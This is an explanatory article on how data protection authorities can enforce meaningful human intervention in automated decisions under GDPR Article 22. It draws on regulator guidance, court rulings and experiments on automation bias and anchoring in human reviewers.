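# How Data Protection Authorities Can Get Human Intervention Built into AI Systems

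## What is human intervention in an automated decision?

Human intervention is a safeguard in data protection law in which a person examines an automated output or decision about someone and has the power to change it. In the European Union, it rests mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and restricts fully automated decisions that have serious consequences for people. Banks, employers, delivery platforms and benefit offices use systems that fall under Article 22 or come close to it, and many of these now rely on machine learning. Independent public bodies called data protection authorities supervise how organisations apply the rule.

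### A refused loan

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by Article 22. Suppose a woman applies to an online bank for a loan of €10,000. She enters her income, rent and employment details in a form, and the bank's software adds her repayment history, bought from a credit agency. A statistical model trained on the records of earlier borrowers uses these data to estimate how likely she is to keep up with repayments, and expresses the estimate as a score. She scores 540, below the bank's cut-off of 600, so the software sends her a refusal within seconds. But she changed jobs last month, and the income on file covers only two weeks of pay.

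A bank employee could have noticed the odd income figure before the model ran. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), published by the Dutch authority (AP), describes similar errors, such as a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud, or an address field that is empty because the person lives at a protected address. A human would quickly recognise the comma as a typing error. A loan officer could also have opened the file after the model produced the score but before the bank sent the refusal. After the refusal, the applicant could have objected, and an employee could have reopened her case.

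People had shaped the outcome long before she applied, by choosing the data, training the model and setting the cut-off at 600. Those choices affect every applicant, but nobody who made them looked at her case, and Article 22 is usually read as not covering those choices. In *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, the legal scholars Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) place the article's safeguards in the stage when an organisation uses a system, after its development. They also cite Marco Almada, who thinks this reading is too narrow and expects intervention during design to be more effective. The loan suggests why he might be right, since an officer can step in between the score and the refusal only if somebody has designed the process to pause there.

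### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The decision must be both fully automated and significant, as the refused loan was. A film recommendation doesn't qualify because its effects are trivial, and a judge's sentence doesn't qualify because a person decides it.

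Sometimes the score itself counts as the decision. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, explains this in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, citing a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that producing a score is an automated decision when another organisation relies on it decisively. If the credit agency had calculated the 540 and the bank had simply followed it, Article 22 would have bound the agency too.

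The authorities read the paragraph as a prohibition, although the word "right" suggests that the applicant has to invoke it. Lazcoz and de Hert find that most legal scholars also read it as a prohibition. On that reading, the bank has to comply whether or not anyone objects, and an authority can act without waiting for a complaint.

Paragraph 2 lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception.

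Under paragraph 3, a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) that relies on contract or consent must protect the person's rights with suitable measures. These must include at least the chance to get human intervention, to give their own view and to contest the decision. The three safeguards depend on each other. An employee who ran the same data through the same model would get 540 again, so the applicant needs a way to tell the bank about her new job, and telling it helps little unless the employee can change the result. Lazcoz and de Hert therefore treat human intervention here as a minimum requirement that serves the right to contest.

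Where a law authorises the decision, paragraph 3 does not apply. That law must contain its own safeguards, but the GDPR does not specify which, and member states have chosen different ones. Under paragraph 4, solely automated decisions may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest laid down in law.

Before the GDPR began to apply in 2018, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive already restricted solely automated decisions that evaluated people, such as assessments of their creditworthiness. It had very little effect. Lazcoz and de Hert, drawing on earlier scholarship, write that authorities rarely enforced it, few people understood it and organisations easily got around it. They fear that Article 22 will fare no better, though they also see grounds for optimism. They propose treating human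 intervention less as an individual's right and more as part of the controller's accountability, its general duty under the GDPR to be able to demonstrate that it complies. This matters for enforcement because an authority can inspect the documents and practices that such a duty produces, without relying on individuals to know about their right and have the energy to use it.

Similar rules bind the police and the agencies that process air passenger data. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but now has its own wording, based on "meaningful human involvement" (*Article 22A*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

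The EU text may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that included a restructured Article 22. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded jointly. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked the legislators to clarify the changes on automated decisions. They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. By March 2026 the governments seemed to have dropped the restructuring from their first compromise draft, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi.

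A smaller change survived at least until May. A recital in that month's draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would let a controller use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. At present, one can argue that a bank with loan officers does not *need* a machine to decide alone. The recital would make that argument much harder, so more refusals could lawfully go out without anyone looking at them first, and more would depend on what happens when the applicant complains. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported the next day that talks must wait until the European Parliament has settled its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two agree.

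### Before the decision, or on request

Article 22 thus leads to two quite different jobs for a human.

In review before the decision, the loan officer reads the file while the refusal is still a proposal. If his involvement is real, the decision is not solely automated and the prohibition does not apply. The EU authorities' guidelines on Article 22 give the example of a bank that considers a borrower's credit score before granting a mortgage, and whose staff add a meaningful assessment before any decision reaches the customer. In review on request, the software's refusal takes effect, and a person reconsiders it only if the applicant asks.

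The Commission used both models in its 2020 White Paper on AI, which Lazcoz and de Hert set beside Article 22. Only a human might reject an application for social security benefits, while an AI system might reject a credit card application provided that a human could review the rejection later. (The White Paper also listed stop buttons and built-in operating limits, with driverless cars as the example. Those control a machine in motion and have little to do with a decision on one person's file.)

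A bank that has an officer review a refusal before it is issued escapes both the prohibition in Article 22 and the safeguards in paragraph 3. The applicant then has no right under Article 22 to a second look or to contest the result. Lazcoz and de Hert point out that she also has no individual right to learn that an officer was involved. So a bank has a reason to install an officer who does nothing except click. The guidelines forbid controllers to fabricate human involvement to avoid Article 22, but from the outside a fabricated review looks the same as a real one, because the applicant receives a refusal in either case.

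The two kinds of review also need different designs. Review before the decision has to handle many cases. The software must hold back each output until the officer has acted, show the officer the file as well as the score, and allow a different outcome to be entered. The officer also needs enough time to review each case. The AEPD gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which comes to about 21 pages a minute. Some decisions leave the officer no time because they take effect at once, as when the flight departs or the gym's entrance stays shut.

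Review on request involves fewer cases, but each one comes after the harm has begun. The bank has to tell the applicant that a machine made the decision and where she can object. It has to keep the data, the score and the model version from the day of the decision, or the reviewer cannot reconstruct what happened. It also needs somewhere to record the new facts she brings, and a way to undo the refusal, including any trace of it that has reached other lenders. An organisation could be good at review before the decision and still be unable to handle review on request. The AP wrote its guidance for review before the decision, but considers the same components relevant to review on request.

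The two kinds of review also catch different mistakes. Reuben Binns, whose work Lazcoz and de Hert discuss, objects that a successful challenge takes resources and privileges that people do not share equally, so review on request tends to help those who are already better off. He adds that people complain about loans wrongly refused and never about loans wrongly granted. Complaints are therefore a skewed sample, and a bank that relied on them alone would have a poor idea of how often its model errs. For these reasons, Lazcoz and de Hert consider review on request the weaker option from a human rights perspective. That seems right with regard to coverage. But only review on request reliably brings in the applicant, the one person who knows about the new job. An officer who reads the file beforehand may have no better information than the model had. A bank can offer both, though Article 22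 does not require it to.

### Who does what, and what an authority can do

The applicant is the affected person, whom the GDPR calls the "data subject". The officer who examines her case is the reviewer, whom the AP calls the "assessor". The bank is the controller and has the duties set out in Article 22. The developer built the scoring software and may be the bank's own engineering team or an outside vendor. The AP also addresses "designers", the people inside an organisation who work out how the intervention will run, whether or not they wrote any of the software.

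This division of labour causes much of the difficulty. A vendor may have decided years earlier whether the screen has a field for replacing the score, and the bank decides how many files an officer gets each day. The officer controls neither but is supposed to make the safeguard work. The GDPR applies to the vendor mostly through the bank, although the EU's AI Act adds design duties for developers of high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, those duties will apply only from December 2027, after a postponement that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

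The data protection authority stands outside all this and supervises it. The GDPR gives every authority broadly the same powers, chiefly in Articles 57 and 58:

- It can advise, by publishing guidance and by answering controllers who consult it about risky plans.
- It can investigate, on a complaint or on its own initiative. It may demand information, carry out audits and enter premises.
- It can order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law, or restrict or ban the processing.
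- It can fine. For breaches of people's rights, Article 22 included, the ceiling is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Authorities have used these powers in cases about human intervention. In 2021 the Italian authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, one of its findings was that the company lacked the safeguards of paragraph 3 for decisions about its riders.

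Article 22 requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not specify what the loan officer's screen must show, how many officers a bank needs for a thousand applications, or what test would reveal whether they notice a wrong score. The guidelines are a little more specific, since they call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the AP wrote in 2025 that what makes human intervention meaningful "has not yet been fully defined".

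This openness can be defended, because a benefit office and a delivery platform need different arrangements. Lazcoz and de Hert want controllers to have room to fit the intervention to the evidence and to justify their choice in a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. But a bank could use the same freedom to add a button and claim that this is oversight. In a particular case, an authority can use Article 58 to order compliance "in a specified manner" and by a set date, so it could require the pause, the staffing level or the test that the legislators left out.

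## When does human involvement count as meaningful?

Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the GDPR does not say how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. Large fines can depend on the answer. The AP fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that the company had deactivated drivers' accounts by fully automated means and told drivers too little about it, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

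### The test in the European guidelines

Authorities in the EU start from guidelines that they adopted through the Article 29 Working Party in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Lawyers still call the guidelines by their document number, WP251. The Working Party's successor, the EDPB, endorsed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they remain the common reference point, and the AEPD bases its own advice on them.

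Under WP251, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record in its DPIA how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

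The guidelines give an example of human involvement that counts as meaningful. A system produces what is in effect a recommendation about someone, and a person reviews it and considers other factors before making the final decision.

Job descriptions and software permissions show an outsider whether an officer has authority, and training records give some evidence of competence. Influence and consideration are harder to check, because they depend on what the officer does in the few minutes he spends with a file. A record of never changing an outcome is suspicious but not conclusive, since a careful officer would also have changed nothing if the system had been right every time. WP251 sets no minimum rate of disagreement, and it could hardly do so without knowing how often the system errs.

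### When the score is already the decision

The guidelines assume that an investigator knows which step is the decision. The Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 complicated that assumption. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

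The Court disagreed, at least where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection. The lender usually cannot explain the score because it does not know how the agency produced it, and the agency, which does know, would have escaped the rules on automated decisions.

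Under the ruling, a credit agency needs one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 for its own scoring. It normally has no contract with the loan applicant, but the contract exception refers to a contract with "a data controller", so the agency could argue that the bank's contract is enough. If it relies on contract or consent, it must also offer human intervention. This requirement suits an agency poorly, because its employees can correct a wrong repayment record and recalculate the score but cannot grant the loan.

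In a further ruling on 27 February 2025, the Court held that controllers must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A controller that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the authority or a court, and cannot simply refuse to answer. Rijo reports that three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide an explanation that met this standard.

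Whether the agency has made a decision depends on how the bank uses the score, which the agency cannot see. A bank that rejects everyone below 600 clearly draws strongly on the score. If an officer weighs the score against payslips, rent and a phone call with the applicant, the agency is probably just supplying information, as SCHUFA claimed to be doing. The ruling sets no threshold between these situations, so a careful agency has reason to ask its customers, in the contract, how they will use its scores.

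The AEPD describes the ruling as covering a controller that generates a value about a person and passes it to another controller. That description does not fit a vendor that sells scoring software for the bank to run on its own data.

The ruling does not bind British courts. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates scores from decisions in its examples in *What is ADM?* (2026). In one, an insurer infers from drivers' social media posts whether they are safe, turns this into a risk score and uses the score to set the premium. The ICO treats the scoring as profiling and the setting of the premium as an automated decision. Both steps take place inside one company, so the example does not show how the ICO would treat an outside firm that supplied the score. The ICO warns that organisations that misidentify the decision are more likely to look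 for human involvement at the wrong point.

### How authorities have filled in the test

Several authorities have since tried to make the test more concrete. The AEPD lists aspects of the reviewer that a controller should assess. The AP published draft guidance for consultation in March 2025 and announced the final version that July, in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). California's privacy regulator defined human involvement in binding rules in 2025, which businesses must comply with from January 2027. Under these rules, the human decision-maker must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

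The ICO published its version on 31 March 2026, in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The text was still a draft in mid-November, so the wording may change. The consultation had closed on 29 May, and the ICO's status page, *Technology*, gave winter 2026 as the date for the final version. On 13 November, the ICO's online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. By then a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions. The guidance will also feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

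All four authorities require that the reviewer be able to change the outcome, but they differ in how far they look beyond formal authority. The AEPD gives the example of a prison officer in a parole case who can alter neither an algorithm's prediction of the inmate's risk of reoffending nor the judge's decision. The AP describes a manager who receives an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person. He may well have formal authority to change the outcome, but he has never received instructions for changing anything in the system. The AEPD also wants controllers to look for pressure on reviewers. An organisation that has invested in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many outputs they can dispute, or make them suffer for disputing one. The ICO's draft and the Californian rules contain nothing this specific,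 though the ICO does require "discretion" as well as authority.

Regulators also differ on what the reviewer must know. "Competence" in WP251 could mean either legal power or skill, and the AEPD treats the two separately. For an automated medical diagnosis, it expects the reviewer to be a health professional from the relevant specialty. The ICO wants reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The AP asks for at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Because one person may be unable to master both the subject and the technology, it suggests a team of caseworkers and colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. California's requirement appears to be the lightest, since a loan officer could meet it by knowing how to read and use a credit score, without knowing for which groups of borrowers the score tends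 to be wrong.

The most important difference may be in which information the reviewer has to consider. WP251 calls for "all the relevant data", and the AP takes this to include facts that the system never had. In its example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. The AP adds that if assessors are not free to decide whether they need more information, the decision could still count as solely automated. California's rules also mention other relevant information. The ICO's draft, by contrast, requires the reviewer to consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based".

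The ICO's wording, read literally, could cover only the data that went into the system. One of its examples suggests this reading. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews that data and issues a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement but does not mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late. The AP's assessor would have looked for a reason, such as the dentist's appointment. A bank could follow the ICO's example and still miss the loan applicant's new job, because the job was not in the data. The ICO may not intend this result, since it describes its criteria as non-exhaustive, and the final text could easily clarify this.

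The ICO is the strictest on coverage. A reviewer must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while the outcome can still change, and must meet the criteria for every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked, although sampling is still useful for testing reviewers. Designing or building the system does not count either, because it happens long before any real decision. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part. This is much more demanding than the ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, under which it was enough that someone "weighs up and interprets the result" before applying it. WP251 has no explicit rule on spot checks, but they should not be enough there either, because Article 22 protects each person against a decision about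 them, and checking someone else's file does not provide that protection.

The AEPD requires that reviewers have enough time for each decision. The AP accepts that there is no ideal length for a review, because it depends on the context, but warns that daily quotas and targets can leave assessors with too little time. Neither the ICO's criteria nor California's definition sets a time, though both require the reviewer to do things that take time.

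The AP's guidance also looks furthest beyond the reviewer, with four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The human part covers the factors a person can consider, the use of discretion, and competence. The technology part covers how the system influences that person, such as through the screen or the order of information. Process includes timing, workload, authority and support, and governance includes training, testing and monitoring. A well-qualified assessor's involvement might therefore not count as meaningful if the software allows only a yes or a no where she could previously find a tailored solution. According to the AP, the more a person has to adapt to an algorithm, the more automated the decision becomes. This breadth leaves the guidance without a clear threshold for meaningful involvement. The AP presents its questions as a tool and expressly not as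 a checklist, so two organisations could give the same answers and still disagree about whether Article 22 applies.

The consequences of failing the test also differ between the UK and the EU. Since 5 February 2026, British law, unlike Article 22, has permitted most solely automated decisions with significant effects if the organisation puts safeguards in place, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A British employer can therefore admit that nobody meaningfully reviews its rejections and offer the safeguards instead. An EU employer has to find an exception first, so it has a stronger reason to insist that its human review is meaningful.

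### Legal status and effectiveness

A decision can satisfy a legal definition and still be wrong. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and derive four conditions for a person to be effective in that role.

The person must have causal power, meaning the means to intervene. For the loan officer, this is a working way to stop or replace a refusal. He also needs access to the relevant information about the applicant and the system. He needs self-control, meaning the freedom to make up his own mind and follow through, which exhaustion or a manager's threats could take away. Finally, he must have fitting intentions. An officer who wants only to clear his queue could fail to protect applicants even if he has all the power and information he needs.

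Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the conditions on power, information and freedom is morally responsible for the outcome. This implies that a bank cannot fairly blame its officer for refusals issued in his name if it gives him neither the case file nor the time to review it.

The conditions on means and information overlap heavily with the authorities' lists, and the AEPD's concern with pressure is close to the condition on freedom. The condition on intentions has no clear legal counterpart. The AEPD mentions diligence and recommends continuous review of the process to check for it, but a regulator can't easily establish a reviewer's intentions.

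Under the legal test, a decision is either solely automated or not, and different rules apply in each case. The effectiveness of human review is a matter of degree, and depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how much harm that prevents. Review can therefore be effective without changing a decision's legal status, and can pass the legal test while still missing errors. For example, an auditor who checks one loan refusal in fifty might notice that the model misreads part-time income and have it fixed. She may help thousands of applicants, but the refusals she never opened remain solely automated. Another bank officer might read every file with care and have full authority, but be wrongly persuaded by the score in a tenth of cases. His decisions probably pass the legal test, but the bank still refuses people it should have accepted.

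Some legal texts combine the two ideas. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, which the AP uses to help interpret the GDPR, human oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues start from a similar purpose. But the AP also cautions that people have their own biases and sometimes judge certain factors less well than an algorithm. More human influence makes a decision less automated but does not necessarily improve it.

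### Three cases

An employer's software ranks 500 applicants by predicted suitability, and the recruiter opens only the top 20. If she reads their answers and CVs before she chooses, her decisions about those 20 may well satisfy every test of meaningful involvement. The other 480 applicants are rejected without any human considering the decision.

*Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO's report on its findings among employers that use automated recruitment tools, describes a manager who can see every candidate's score and answers. He is trained to review all the scores, but he concentrates on candidates marked "green" and rejects those marked "red" after a glance. The ICO considers the "red" rejections solely automated. The recruiter with 500 applicants does not even glance at the 480 she rejects, so those rejections must be solely automated too. WP251 leads to the same result because she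 had no influence on them, and so does California's definition because she did not review them. The same hiring round therefore produces some decisions that are solely automated and some that are not, and the recruiter never sees the applicants who most need the safeguards.

Decisions without meaningful human involvement are probably common. Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence it saw indicated that the tools were making them. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

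Even if a human chose the number 20, the system still evaluates each person when it ranks them by suitability. For simple rules, the ICO accepts that the machine only carries out a human decision, for example when it declines payment cards that a shop decided in advance not to take. An employer could probably filter out applicants who lack a required driving licence on the same basis. Cases in between are harder, such as a minimum of three years' relevant experience where the software decides which experience is relevant.

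It also matters who bears the consequences of the selection. According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, the AP has concluded that public bodies need no special legislation to select people automatically for a closer look, as long as any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. When an agency selects people for a fraud check, a human reviews those selected and nothing happens to the rest. In recruitment, by contrast, the harm falls on the people the software leaves out.

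Suppose a bank's loan officer has the authority to change any refusal, has completed his training, and can open the full file. But he spends about ten seconds on each case, or 360 cases an hour, and almost always clicks "confirm". Under WP251, the refusals are solely automated because he routinely applies the system's results without influencing them. The AEPD would reach the same view because he lacks time, diligence, or both, and the ICO would consider him a rubber stamp.

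Ten seconds can be enough when a file is clear. An experienced officer may quickly see that an applicant's debts are several times her income. An authority would therefore also want to know whether the officer opened the documents, whether he slows down for unusual cases, and whether he has ever departed from the score. California's definition leaves the bank more room to argue. The bank could say that its officer knows how to use the score, looks at it together with a summary of the file, and is free to change the result. The regulator would have to answer that nobody can "analyse" a loan application in ten seconds, but the definition sets no minimum time to support that answer.

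Sterz and colleagues' conditions help to identify the fault. If a quota forces the pace, the officer lacks the freedom to act, and the bank has to change his workload. If he has plenty of time but does not care, his intentions are the problem, and a lighter workload won't help. The legal classification is the same in both cases. If an outside agency supplies the score, the officer's fast clicking is also evidence that the bank draws strongly on it, and under SCHUFA, Article 22 then applies to the agency too.

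**A benefits officer who has the full file and can depart from the score.** A benefits office uses a score to predict whether a claimant is eligible. The officer sees the score and the complete file, may telephone the claimant, and can decide differently without asking a superior. This arrangement comes closest to what the authorities describe, and if she really does weigh the file in each case, the decision is not solely automated under WP251. (California's definition would not apply, since the state's privacy law covers businesses and not public bodies.)

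Even this officer's involvement may not be meaningful. She can depart from the score but may never consider doing so, and the ICO would want her to meet its criteria for every claimant, including the routine ones. If she knows benefits law thoroughly but not how the software calculates the score, the ICO and the AP would find her training insufficient. A full file can also be out of date. If the claimant lost a job last week, the officer will learn of it only if she asks, which the AP would encourage but the ICO's draft does not clearly require.

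An authority could establish from the DPIA, the training records and the software that this officer can depart from the score. It would need cases where somebody already knows the right answer to learn whether she does so when the score is wrong.

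## Why do human reviewers often fail to correct automated decisions?

Researchers have often run the kind of check that the benefits officer's case calls for, by giving people tasks with known answers, adding machine advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording what people do with it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which the AI's advice was correct in three-quarters of the trials. Participants often overrode the advice, in 30.5% of all trials, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They overrode wrong advice 39% of the time and correct advice 28% of the time, which is only a little better than overriding at random.

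The researchers also compared four versions of the interface and found that the version affected how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. In one version, participants accepted more correct advice than in another (77.4% against 67.8%) but caught fewer errors (35.4% against 43.8%). An authority therefore can't tell from an override rate alone whether reviewers protect anyone. A bank could raise the rate by telling its loan officers to be more sceptical, but they might reverse more sound decisions as well as more bad ones.

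### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it has led people in aviation and similar work to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on its wrong advice. A loan officer with this bias might approve a risky loan because no warning appeared, or confirm a refusal even though the payslip in front of him shows a different income from the one on file.

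Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where experts can establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

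Explanations do not reliably help reviewers catch a system's errors. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues gave 220 clinicians recommendations for treating depression, some of them wrong. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose worse treatments than they did unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a later review of medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also describes an experiment with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without any.

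Doctors who consult language models have the same difficulty. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Since they all had access to recommendations, the trial did not test whether flawed advice was worse than none. In a later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, showing doctors cues about the likely accuracy of the advice raised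 their scores by 7.6 points.

Reviewers also sometimes leave errors uncorrected to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable views of AI. If the bank's software lets an officer confirm a refusal with one click but requires a written justification for changing it, he has a reason to confirm it before he has read anything.

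Reviewers may still fail to correct the system when a bank sends them only the cases in which it is unsure, because those are also the cases in which it is most likely to mislead them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI model was wrong in 76 of the 122 low-confidence cases that went to people. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been chance. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

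Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not always adopt a system's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Wholesale copying would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart. But the comparison did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught, which is what matters for a safeguard.

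### Anchoring on the first information seen

A reviewer who distrusts a system can still be swayed by its answer because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number seen before forming a judgement. A loan officer who sees a score of 540 before reading the payslips may see a risky borrower in payslips that might have looked unremarkable if he had read them first.

The AP gives the example of an assessor who interviews a job applicant and concludes that she lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given her a 9 for leadership based on her cover letter. The assessor can't explain his impression with the precision of a score, so he may start to doubt himself.

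In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased AI recommendations can influence people screening job applicants. They asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two candidates were White, two were similarly qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was unqualified. Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants selected White and non-White candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI recommended candidates from only one group, participants favoured that group up to 90% of the time. When the simulated AI had a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, participants reproduced it almost exactly.

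Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still moved strongly towards non-White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. This looks more like anchoring than trust, although Wilson and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the two. Because the candidates were about equally qualified, participants also lost nothing by following the AI. Recruiters might resist the AI's recommendations more when they see real differences between candidates.

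A score can also influence decisions without improving them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a score that did not improve their accuracy and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in their decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) attributes part of the problem to people deciding after they see the AI's output, because the outcome then depends on their ability to recognise whether the output is right. It reports more accurate results when the person and the AI decided independently and a tiebreaker settled their disagreements.

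### Unjustified distrust of algorithms

Some reviewers show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a system's output in favour of their own judgement even when the system is more accurate. In the experiments behind *Beyond AI advice*, people relied on the AI too little overall and were also poor at telling its good advice from its bad. Reliance can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

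The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, found both distrust and undue influence in a single experiment with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. In February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a trust game. In the game, each person received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. Their "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. Their "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent,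 Germans.

That summer, each professional looked at twelve pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone, a third saw a fair model's recommendations, and a third saw a generic model's. The professionals earned more if a chosen applicant had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

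The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, despite the warning, and considered it just as fair. The advice did not improve their results either. Bankers who decided alone got back 109 units on average for every 100 they lent, and those with the generic AI got back 110. If they had always followed its recommendations, they would have got back 120. That gap may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people and did not check them against a separate group.

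Yet the AI changed who was chosen. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version of the study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that professionals who decided alone favoured women on average. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The longer report's results are less clear-cut. In one analysis, the disadvantage for men shrank overall but fully reversed only among male professionals. Professionals also chose fewer Italians with the generic AI, while the fair AI did not change German professionals' bias against Italians. The professionals' previously stated preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

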